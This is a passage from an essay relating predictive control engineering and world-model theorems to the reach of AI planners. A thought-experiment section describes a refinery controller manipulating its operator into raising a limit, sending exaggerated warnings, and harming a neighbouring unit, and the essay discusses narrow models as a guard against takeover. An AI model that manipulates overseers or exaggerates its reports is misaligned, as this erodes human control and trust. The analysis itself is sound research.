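The gains still depend on the plant. With only the proportional term, the small tank's loop is unstable if K_P is above 3.6. Like a predictive controller with a faulty model, a PID controller has to be designed for the correct direction of the plant's response and roughly the correct size.

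A PID loop, the simpler kind of controller, steers one output with one input and doesn't anticipate limits or the effects of other loops. Refineries therefore use PID loops to adjust the valves and a predictive controller above them to set the loops' targets. The predictive controller's model describes the plant with these loops running, so it can leave out much of how the valves behave.

### Planning from raw records

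Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler (2018), in *Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, describe a controller that plans ahead without fitting an equation. It relies on a property of linear plants, that any weighted sum of possible histories is also a possible history. Suppose the tank starts at 10 degrees, cools to 8 with the heater off, and then goes to 7.4 with the heater at 2. This short record contains two pieces, which the controller can combine:

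| | Temperature now | Heater | Next temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First piece | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Second piece | 8 | 2 | 7.4 |
| −1.1 × first + 2 × second | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The last row correctly predicts what happens at 5 degrees with the heater at 4, without anyone working out the coefficients 0.8 and 0.5. The real controller uses longer pieces. The first part of the weighted sum has to match the latest measurements, which fixes the plant's state, and the rest is the plan. Finding the best weights is still a convex quadratic program. Coulson and colleagues prove that, for a linear plant and noise-free data, this controller makes exactly the same moves as MPC with a perfect model.

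Willems' fundamental lemma gives conditions under which a record is rich enough. The plant must be linear and controllable, meaning its inputs can take it from any state to any other. For pieces of length L and a plant with n states, the input must be persistently exciting of order L + n. With one input, this means that no fixed weighted sum of L + n consecutive input values is zero throughout the record. A constant input fails at order 2 because the difference between consecutive values is always zero. With m inputs, the record needs at least (m + 1)(L + n) − 1 samples.

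The lemma still requires informative data. The earlier records from a controller that always applied u = −0.4y could not identify a model, and they don't help here either. Every piece has the form (y, −0.4y, 0.7y), and no weighted sum of such pieces describes any other input. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) calls the lemma an experiment design result, because engineers can use it to choose the inputs for a test. Engineers save the work of choosing and fitting an equation, but they still have to run the plant test, which in a refinery was probably the more expensive part.

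Coulson and colleagues tried the method on a simulated quadcopter with nonlinear behaviour and noisy measurements. They recorded 214 samples, or about 21 seconds of flight, which is exactly the lemma's minimum for that case. To limit the effect of noise, they penalized large weights and allowed a small mismatch with the latest measurements. Over 30 repetitions, the method consistently did better on the control objective and broke fewer limits than MPC with a linear model identified from data. They advise caution about this result but suggest that choosing the model, state estimate and plan together helps.

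It is debatable how far the method does without a model. *On the equivalence of direct and indirect data-driven predictive control approaches* (Mattsson, Bonassi and colleagues, 2024) shows that several such methods are equivalent to fitting a model and then letting plans deviate from it. The paper also illustrates why performance tends to get worse with more data if the penalty stays fixed, so the advantage on 214 samples may not last on longer records.

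Skipping the fit also gives the solver more work, because this controller needs a weight for every piece of the record, whereas a fitted model condenses a long record into a few coefficients. According to *RDS-DeePC* (2025), a direct solution for a record of 5,000 samples takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations at every control step, and this count grows with the cube of the number of pieces. Its method therefore selects only part of the data.

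### A drone race between two methods

Reinforcement learning can produce a controller that doesn't plan during operation. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts a policy (a function from observations to actions) to collect more reward. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero et al., 2023) compared such a policy with two predictive controllers on a drone that had to fly through seven gates as fast as possible.

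The first predictive controller followed a time-optimal trajectory that took hours to compute in advance. The second, a contouring controller, maximized progress along a path while staying close to it, and set its own timing. The policy was a neural network with two layers of 256 units. Its reward was the reduction in distance to the next gate, with small penalties for rotating and a large one for crashing.

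All three methods started from the same simple model of the drone. Song and colleagues then tested them on that model with some random variation, on a more realistic simulator and on the real drone:

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
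| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The policy was the slowest on the simple model, but its performance dropped far less when the model was wrong. Earlier predictive controllers had flown this track more reliably only by going slower. They took 6.12 seconds with reduced thrust and 5.8 seconds after an expert had tuned the controller at the track. On a more powerful drone, a policy of this kind also beat three professional pilots, although it used a motion capture system and reacted with less delay.

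Song and colleagues next tested whether the learning method or the objective explained the difference. A policy trained with reinforcement learning to follow the time-optimal trajectory tracked it less closely than the predictive controller did, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimizer. Both failed in the realistic simulator. The researchers then trained two policies without randomly varying the drone's physics, one to follow the trajectory and one to maximize gate progress. Only the gate-progress policy got through every gate in the realistic simulator. They conclude that reinforcement learning did better because it could optimize a better objective. A drone that falls behind a fixed trajectory may attempt an impossible manoeuvre to catch up, while one that only has to reach the next gate can take any feasible route.

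### What a defender of predictive control can reply

The policy still depended on a model, since it learned entirely in a simulator. Song and colleagues carefully identified the real drone's dynamics and included its measured delay in training. They also varied the drag and thrust, which were hard to measure. A faster low-level controller turned the policy's commands into motor signals, much as PID loops do in a refinery. The policy therefore needed system identification too, but it used the resulting model in training rather than in flight.

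This reply shows that the policy involved modelling. It doesn't explain why the policy won, because the predictive controllers had the same basic model. The policy may have won partly because its training covered many variations of the drone, while each predictive controller planned for only one.

A second reply is that the predictive controllers could have been better. In *MPCC++*, Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) took the gates out of the contouring controller's objective and instead made the controller keep the drone inside a tunnel that narrows at each gate. On the real drone, this cut the average lap from 5.67 to 5.41 seconds and raised the success rate from 59% to 100%. Adding aerodynamic effects learned from real flights cut the lap to 5.38 seconds. The learned policy's figures in the comparison, 5.35 seconds and 85%, match those of Song and colleagues exactly, so they probably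 come from the earlier flights. The new controller's success rate is based on only about ten runs, so the two methods look roughly equal.

Most of this gain on the real drone came from reformulating the problem, and very little came from the better model. This fits Song and colleagues' diagnosis, even though the reliability ranking is the reverse of theirs. Krinner and colleagues acknowledge that their controller took considerably more engineering effort than reinforcement learning does.

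A predictive controller can optimize gate progress, as reinforcement learning does, but this objective isn't always the better one. Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, optimized it with MPPI, a sampling planner that doesn't need smooth objectives. With MPPI, a real drone took 6.56 seconds using gate progress and 7.13 using contouring. With a conventional solver and the contouring objective, it took only 5.84 seconds, because the onboard computer could evaluate only 2,048 of MPPI's sampled plans at a time. In simulation with MPPI, gate progress was slower than contouring on two of three tracks. Zhao and colleagues did not fly a learned policy for comparison, but they point out that such policies tend to overfit the track they trained on, while a predictive controller can replan for a new one.

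Researchers still disagree about which method performs better. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) describes contouring controllers as more consistent at comparable lap times, while *Race to Recovery* (2026) calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach for racing and drifting.

### Does every good controller contain a model?

Three theorems address this question more generally. The best known comes from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator responds to a system's state, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimizing its entropy. If a regulator varies between two responses to the same state that lead to different outcomes, always choosing the one with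 the more common outcome would lower the entropy. The simplest good regulator therefore gives one fixed response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

The good regulator theorem is much weaker than the title of its original paper suggests. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) notes that the theorem covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. The mapping from system states to responses can also be constant. If the outcome depends only on the response, a regulator that always does the same thing can be perfect yet contain no information about the system. The 2025 paper proves a version that covers every good regulator, but the model in it can still be trivial. The original theorem also measures quality by how predictable the outcome is, which is an odd standard, since a heater that always keeps a room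 at 50 degrees meets it perfectly.

Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle for linear systems in the mid-1970s. They assumed that the error dies out for every disturbance or target in a class, even after small changes in the plant. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* summarizes the conclusion that the controlled system must contain a part that can generate all those signals by itself.

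For a constant disturbance, the controller's model is an integrator, which holds its value when its input is zero. A PID controller accumulates error in an integrator, so even this simple controller contains a model, though only of a constant disturbance. Controlling the leaking tank in the section on model error also required a model of a steady drift.

The internal model principle depends on the requirement that the controller tolerate changes in the plant. A heater set to 0.4 times the target brings the small tank to exactly the right temperature without any feedback. If the heater weakens by a fifth, the water settles at 80% of the target, while a loop with an integral term would still reach it. The principle's main limitation here is that it concerns a model of outside signals, and the controller may know very little about the plant itself. Extensions to nonlinear systems need further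 assumptions, one of which *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) describes as difficult to motivate.

### What an agent with many goals must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about the environment itself. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, with fixed probabilities of moving between them and a route from every state to every other. Each goal given to the agent is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

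The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices. In a simplified case, pressing a button opens a door with probability P. The agent may choose between two goals: the door opens at most k times in 100 presses, or more than k times. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal, and its first action can reveal which one it has chosen. If P is 0.3, it switches from the second goal to the first when k is about 30, so an observer can estimate P without looking inside the agent. In general, the error of the estimate is at most

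√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and an agent that makes no mistakes, the bound is 0.1 with 51 subgoals and 0.01 with 5,001. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound is 0.1 with 501 subgoals. An agent that pursues long goals therefore needs an accurate model even if it often fails. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, the bound with 51 subgoals and no mistakes is 0.02, which is larger than P, so the agent's model might give the event zero probability.

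Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only pursues immediate results need not have learned any of these probabilities. This helps explain how the simpler controllers can work without them. A PID loop only has to reduce the present error, and the racing policy has one objective on one track, so neither meets the theorem's condition of handling many different goals. The theorem applies to agents whose goals can change without retraining, as a refinery controller's can when managers switch from maximizing profit to maximizing production.

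One objection is that the condition is very demanding, since an agent that reliably makes the right choice about the button has practically shown that it knows the odds. In reply, Richens and colleagues can point to an experiment in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n. The environment was tiny, though, and a real plant departs from the assumptions in several ways. A crashed drone cannot return to flight, a catalyst ages, and sensors rarely measure the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the last problem.

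The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains enough information for someone else to reconstruct a model of the environment. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to plan. They infer that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment, and possibly much harder.

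## What does the engineering record imply about the reach of an AI planner?

If the theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to an agent, the agent can't handle many different goals without knowing a lot about its environment. The theorem doesn't say what will hold a planner back when somebody gives it a new kind of task. Industry has experience of that, because engineers have moved the same kind of planner from plant to plant for about fifty years. Their experience suggests an argument:

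1. One kind of optimizer works in many domains.
2. Moving it to a new domain means changing the model.
3. Most of the effort and most of the failures lie in the model.
4. Therefore a planner's reach, the range of domains and goals in which it can find plans that work, depends on its models.

According to this argument, a much better search would not help a planner in a domain its model leaves out. The planner's reach would grow only as fast as somebody supplied new models.

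### What survives of the argument

The single optimizer is a family of solvers that work best on convex problems. Planning for robots that make and break contact requires a different kind of search. In a new domain, a planner also needs inputs, limits and an objective, and any of these can matter more than the model.

Identification does seem to take most of the labour where every plant is different. The claim about failures has no such support, because nobody has counted them by cause. Labour is also a poor guide to what limits a planner. Suppose engineers spend 90 hours on a model and 10 on setting up the solver. The controller needs both to run, and engineers can't tell from the hours whether ten more would help more on the model or on the solver. To find out, they have to change one part and keep the rest the same. Such comparisons have pointed to the model on a simulated pasteurisation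 unit, to the search on Venkatesh and colleagues' robot arm, and to the way the task was stated on Krinner and colleagues' racing drone. The industrial record also over-represents plants where planning was easy, because projects without a workable solver rarely got far enough to be included.

Only a narrower conclusion follows, which is that a planner can't choose an action for the sake of an effect its model doesn't predict. It may cause the effect by accident, and a controller that doesn't plan may learn to produce it by trial and error. The narrower conclusion doesn't depend on evidence from refineries, because planning means comparing predicted outcomes. The refinery evidence gives a sense of how much work it can take to extend the predictions to one more plant.

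### AI authors near the precedent

The closest match is LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which proposes a machine with a fast, reactive mode and a slower planning mode. The planning mode follows a predictive controller's loop, in which a world model makes predictions and a cost module scores them. LeCun calls this "essentially what is known as Model-Predictive Control". A trained "critic" estimates the costs that come later, much as a terminal cost does.

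Engineers choose a refinery controller's model and objective, while LeCun's machine learns its world model and part of its cost function. The rest of the cost function stays fixed to keep the machine's behaviour from drifting. Another module, the configurator, adjusts a single world model to each task. LeCun hypothesizes that people and animals also have one adjustable model, which lets them use knowledge from one task in another. If a machine could do this, it would move to a new domain by adjusting its shared model instead of identifying a new one, but it could plan only one complex task at a time.

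LeCun also allows for more than one optimizer. The machine could follow gradients where the predicted cost changes smoothly and use tree search or other methods where it jumps. He agrees with the control engineers that the model is the hard part, writing that designing and training world models are arguably "the main obstacles towards real progress in AI over the next decades". This is an experienced researcher's judgement, and the industrial record can't confirm it for machines that learn from video.

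*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), a LessWrong essay that doesn't mention MPC, separates search from modeling more sharply. It defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan, and it treats gathering information and building models as separate abilities. A route-finding program fits the definition because it accepts any pair of cities, such as Los Angeles and Seattle, and returns a route between them.

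A QP solver also accepts new targets, weights and limits, but only if somebody can write the goal as a quadratic cost. It is debatable whether that range of goals is broad enough. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on johnswentworth's essay, objects that the definition seems to include solving a least-squares problem by inverting a matrix, which is close to what a predictive controller does when no limits bind.

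A search may also need changes before it works in a new domain. An efficient search needs heuristics, or rules about where to look first, and johnswentworth argues in the same essay that these depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Preferring roads that shorten the straight-line distance to the destination helps with most car journeys, but it doesn't help with moderating an online debate. On this view, a planner can switch goals easily within a domain, but a new domain may require new knowledge in the search as well as in the model.

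Part of that knowledge can come from the model itself. If a planner ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, and the length of that line is a useful heuristic for the real maze. Branch and bound similarly lets an on-off pump run at half speed. But ignoring a constraint doesn't always give useful guidance. Suppose the robot's fingertip is on the wrong side of a box and the planner ignores the rule that forces need contact. The easy plan is then to move the box from where the fingertip already is, which doesn't help the planner find a way to the other side.

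In a September 2021 dialogue, Ngo and Yudkowsky, two writers on the risks of advanced AI, discussed whether an AI could excel at science without being good at much else. Ngo imagined a mind that understands mathematics more deeply than people do but perhaps understands nothing else, or only a few other sciences. Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what such abilities have in common will overestimate how separate they are. He described one possible halfway stage as a system that can "reason about causal impacts across only this one preprogrammed domain".

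That description fits a refinery controller well, although neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky mentions MPC in this part of the dialogue. These controllers have worked for decades without becoming competent at anything else. This supports Ngo only weakly, because engineers built the controllers' models separately, while Yudkowsky was talking about what training is likely to produce. He also expected competence to spread more slowly if a system used learning only to recognize patterns and kept the search separate.

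Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects advanced AI to consist of many services with bounded tasks. The chapters on world knowledge, advice and planning don't mention MPC, but two of their claims conflict with the MPC precedent. First, Drexler expects planning methods to differ by field, so that one optimizer would not serve for designing both computer chips and aircraft structures. Second, Drexler argues that a system can know a great deal and still do only one thing: "Bounding task focus does not require bounding world knowledge."

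Drexler's example is machine translation. A good translator needs to know about sport, chemistry and human motives, yet a translation program only turns one text into another. A broad model therefore doesn't by itself give a system broad reach, which also depends on what the system can do and what its designers train it to do. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like translation.

### A refinery controller and its operator

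A thought experiment can separate the effects of the model from those of the inputs. Suppose a controller runs a distillation column that earns one unit of money an hour for each degree of temperature. The operator limits the temperature to 97 degrees, so the controller holds it there. The column would earn two more units an hour if the controller could persuade the operator to raise the limit to 99.

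The controller can't plan to change the limit. It can only adjust valves, and the limit is a constant in its model, so every plan it compares has the same limit. The solver already finds the best of these plans exactly, so a faster computer would return the same valve positions.

Now suppose engineers add the operator to the model but leave the inputs unchanged. The model predicts that the operator will raise the limit to 99 once the temperature has stayed at 96 for eight hours. The controller still can't send a message, but it can run at 96 for eight hours, losing 8 units, and then run at 99, gaining 2 extra units an hour. Over 24 hours, including the first eight, it gains a net 24 units.

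| Hours the controller plans ahead | Gain from first running at 96 |
|---|---|
| 8 | −8 |
| 12 | 0 |
| 24 | +24 |

A controller that plans eight hours ahead predicts only the loss and stays at 97. With a longer horizon, it uses the valves to influence the operator, even though its inputs are the same. To work out what a planner can influence, people therefore need to know both its inputs and what its model predicts those inputs will do.

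Next, suppose engineers restore the original model and let the controller send text to the operator's screen. The messages have no effect in the model, so the matrix B has a column of zeros for the new input. If sending a message carries even a small penalty, the best plan is to send nothing. Without a penalty, all messages score the same, so the QP no longer has a unique minimum and the solver may return any message. The operator may well react to it, but the controller did not choose it for that effect. If the controller keeps re-estimating its model from new data, however, it may learn from the reaction, and its model will then include the operator.

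With both changes, the controller can compare messages the same way it compares valve settings. If the model predicts that a warning about lost production will make the operator raise the limit, sending the warning is the plan with the best score. Nobody has to give the controller a goal of persuading the operator, because the original objective already rewards a higher temperature.

The original solver, however, will no longer work, because there is no halfway point between two words, and a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ possible 20-word messages. A controller could have a perfect model of the operator and still fail to find a persuasive message. Extending the model to a new domain can therefore turn an easy search into a very hard one.

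The objective also affects whether a controller can raise its score by exaggerating. Suppose an accurate report on the column persuades the operator to follow the controller's advice 30% of the time, an exaggerated one does so 90% of the time, and following the advice yields a gain of 2. If the controller maximizes expected gain, the accurate report scores 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and the exaggerated one 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Drexler suggests scoring advice by what would happen if the person followed it, regardless of how likely they are to do so. Both reports then score 2, so exaggerating doesn't raise the score. But Drexler warns that competition between developers may still favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good.

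A narrow model limits what the controller can aim at, but it doesn't prevent side effects. Suppose the column shares a steam pipe with a neighbouring unit that the model leaves out. One plan draws steam gradually, and another draws so much at once that the neighbouring unit shuts down. If the second plan earns slightly more from the column, the controller will choose it. Engineers can prevent this with a limit on steam use if they think of it beforehand. Otherwise the controller needs a broader model and an objective that counts the damage.

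A reader of the dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky proposed keeping an AI's model narrow as a safety measure, by hiding enough details about the physical world and human biology that it couldn't model the world well enough to take over. This might limit what the AI could plan, but it would also keep the AI from foreseeing some of the harm its plans could do. A controller needs to know something about its operators to avoid alarming them, and it could use the same knowledge to influence them. Drexler accepts that tight bounds on knowledge could restrict what an AI can do, but points out that some useful tasks need broad knowledge of the human world.

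### Planners that learn their own models

Engineers supplied the models in the industrial record, but an AI planner may learn its own. It could then extend its reach without engineers, though it would still depend on data. LeCun writes that a world model's quality will depend greatly on the variety of situations and actions in its training data.

He wants machines to learn mostly by observation, because acting in the real world is expensive and can be dangerous. Observation has the same weakness as a plant's ordinary operating records, which can fit several models if the plant was always run by the same rule. Watching many operators with different habits would help. So would reading about other people's experiments, which a refinery's identification software can't do.

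A planner can also run experiments, which makes the line between search and model less clear. In a discussion with Ngo comparing mathematics with science, Yudkowsky pointed out that designing an experiment is itself a planning problem, because the scientist has to search for a set-up whose results will differ depending on which hypothesis is true. Plant tests designed by an optimizer are a modest example.

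Better planning can greatly reduce the number of experiments. Suppose one of 1,024 valves leaks, and an engineer can test any group of valves for a leak. Testing them one at a time can take up to 1,023 tests, while testing half of the remaining valves each time takes 10. The engineer starts with the same knowledge in both cases, but the better plan fills in the missing part of the model, which valve leaks, with about a hundredth of the tests. If AI planners can do this in many domains, improving their search would extend their reach, contrary to the argument from the industrial record.

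Better planning doesn't make each test faster. Ten tests take 20 hours on a plant that needs two hours to respond, however powerful the computer is, but only ten seconds on a program that runs in one second. Planners that learn by experiment should therefore extend their reach soonest in areas such as software, where tests are quick and mistakes are usually reversible, and more slowly where a test takes days or a mistake could cause an explosion. Exact dual control, which includes planning what to learn, is also impractical to compute for all but the smallest plants, so planners will have to use approximations.

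The objective has to reward the planner for experimenting. LeCun suggests including curiosity in the fixed part of the cost function, so that the machine seeks out varied situations to train its world model. A refinery controller that only minimizes its present error has no incentive to experiment.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree about how much a planner needs to act on the world to do good science. Ngo sees this as a matter of degree and thinks science requires much less of it than running a company. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the abilities needed to do it at all. He said that for someone in the 16th century, making one mRNA vaccine would be nearly as hard as making a hundred million. He agreed that an AI that only analysed data it had no part in collecting would lack something important that an active scientist has. In control terms, such an AI could not run a plant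 test and would have to rely on historical records.

### Planners that start with a broad model

Predictive control began with an optimizer, and engineers then supplied models one plant at a time. Large language models reverse this order by learning about many subjects before anyone gives them a task. One model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate other programs. Moving it to a new domain often takes only a new instruction, which is the clearest evidence against the idea that every new domain needs a new model.

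In an early example described by Drexler, Google trained a single translation system on 12 language pairs. It was no larger than Google's system for one pair, but it performed nearly as well as the separate systems. Yudkowsky counted GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as evidence that one fairly simple system can generalize widely. Ngo agreed to some extent, but pointed out that GPT-3 could do many reasoning tasks without being much of an agent.

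The results on model error suggest that such broad knowledge might be useful for control, because feedback mainly requires a model to get the direction of an effect right, and broad knowledge is often enough for that. One can learn from a textbook, for example, that returning more liquid to the top of a distillation column makes the top product purer. A language model with that knowledge might therefore manage many ordinary control loops without a plant test, if it made small moves and waited for their effects.

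An AI planner relying on a broad model would be much less likely to control both products of Skogestad's high-purity distillation column, where even the direction of the right adjustment depends on precise gains. No textbook gives those gains for a particular column, so somebody has to measure them. A broad model can greatly reduce the work on each new plant and still lack the few numbers that matter most for control.

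Robots have a similar problem. A planner needs a model of both scenes and actions, but when Jia and colleagues tried a robot world model in an unfamiliar kitchen, what it had learned about scenes carried over better than what it had learned about actions.

It is also unclear whether a language model has separate parts like a controller's model and solver. According to *Searching for Search*, researchers have "very little idea what kind of algorithms we should expect neural networks to learn". If a network mixes search with knowledge of the world, nobody can replace one and keep the other, so the precedent of swapping a controller's model is weak evidence about that network. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it doesn't specify how an agent arrives at its choices.

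johnswentworth expects training to produce general-purpose search in systems that face varied enough problems. The argument is that training favours compact solutions, and one reusable search takes up less room than many special-purpose ones. In the comments, Ivan Vendrov disputes that training favours compactness in this way, although the essay as a whole made him expect such search more than before. Thane Ruthenis adds another reason to expect it: an agent that keeps meeting new situations can't rely on memorized answers.

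The essay suggests that if training does produce such a search, a system might become much more capable in many domains at once, especially if it has already learned many general heuristics. In the refinery, by contrast, each new model added one plant. The two cases are compatible because an industrial solver lacked a model of each new plant, while a system that already has broad knowledge may lack a good search or the means to act.

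How far competence spreads depends on how much the domains have in common. Yudkowsky's example is that a system trained to drive red cars could also drive blue ones. The colour of the paint doesn't appear in the equations of motion, so the model and the solver both carry over unchanged. A lorry with a trailer would need new equations but could use the same kind of solver. Negotiating the price of the lorry would need a new model, new inputs and probably a different kind of solver.

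Yudkowsky argued that many tasks are closer together than they look. People design cars, he said, although evolution gave them no "Car Design Cortex". Ngo replied that people who don't know how abilities work can also make the opposite mistake and take separate abilities for a single one, and Yudkowsky agreed. Predictive control does little to settle this disagreement. Engineers usually fitted each model to one plant or one type of vehicle, so they seldom learned how much of it would work on a very different system.
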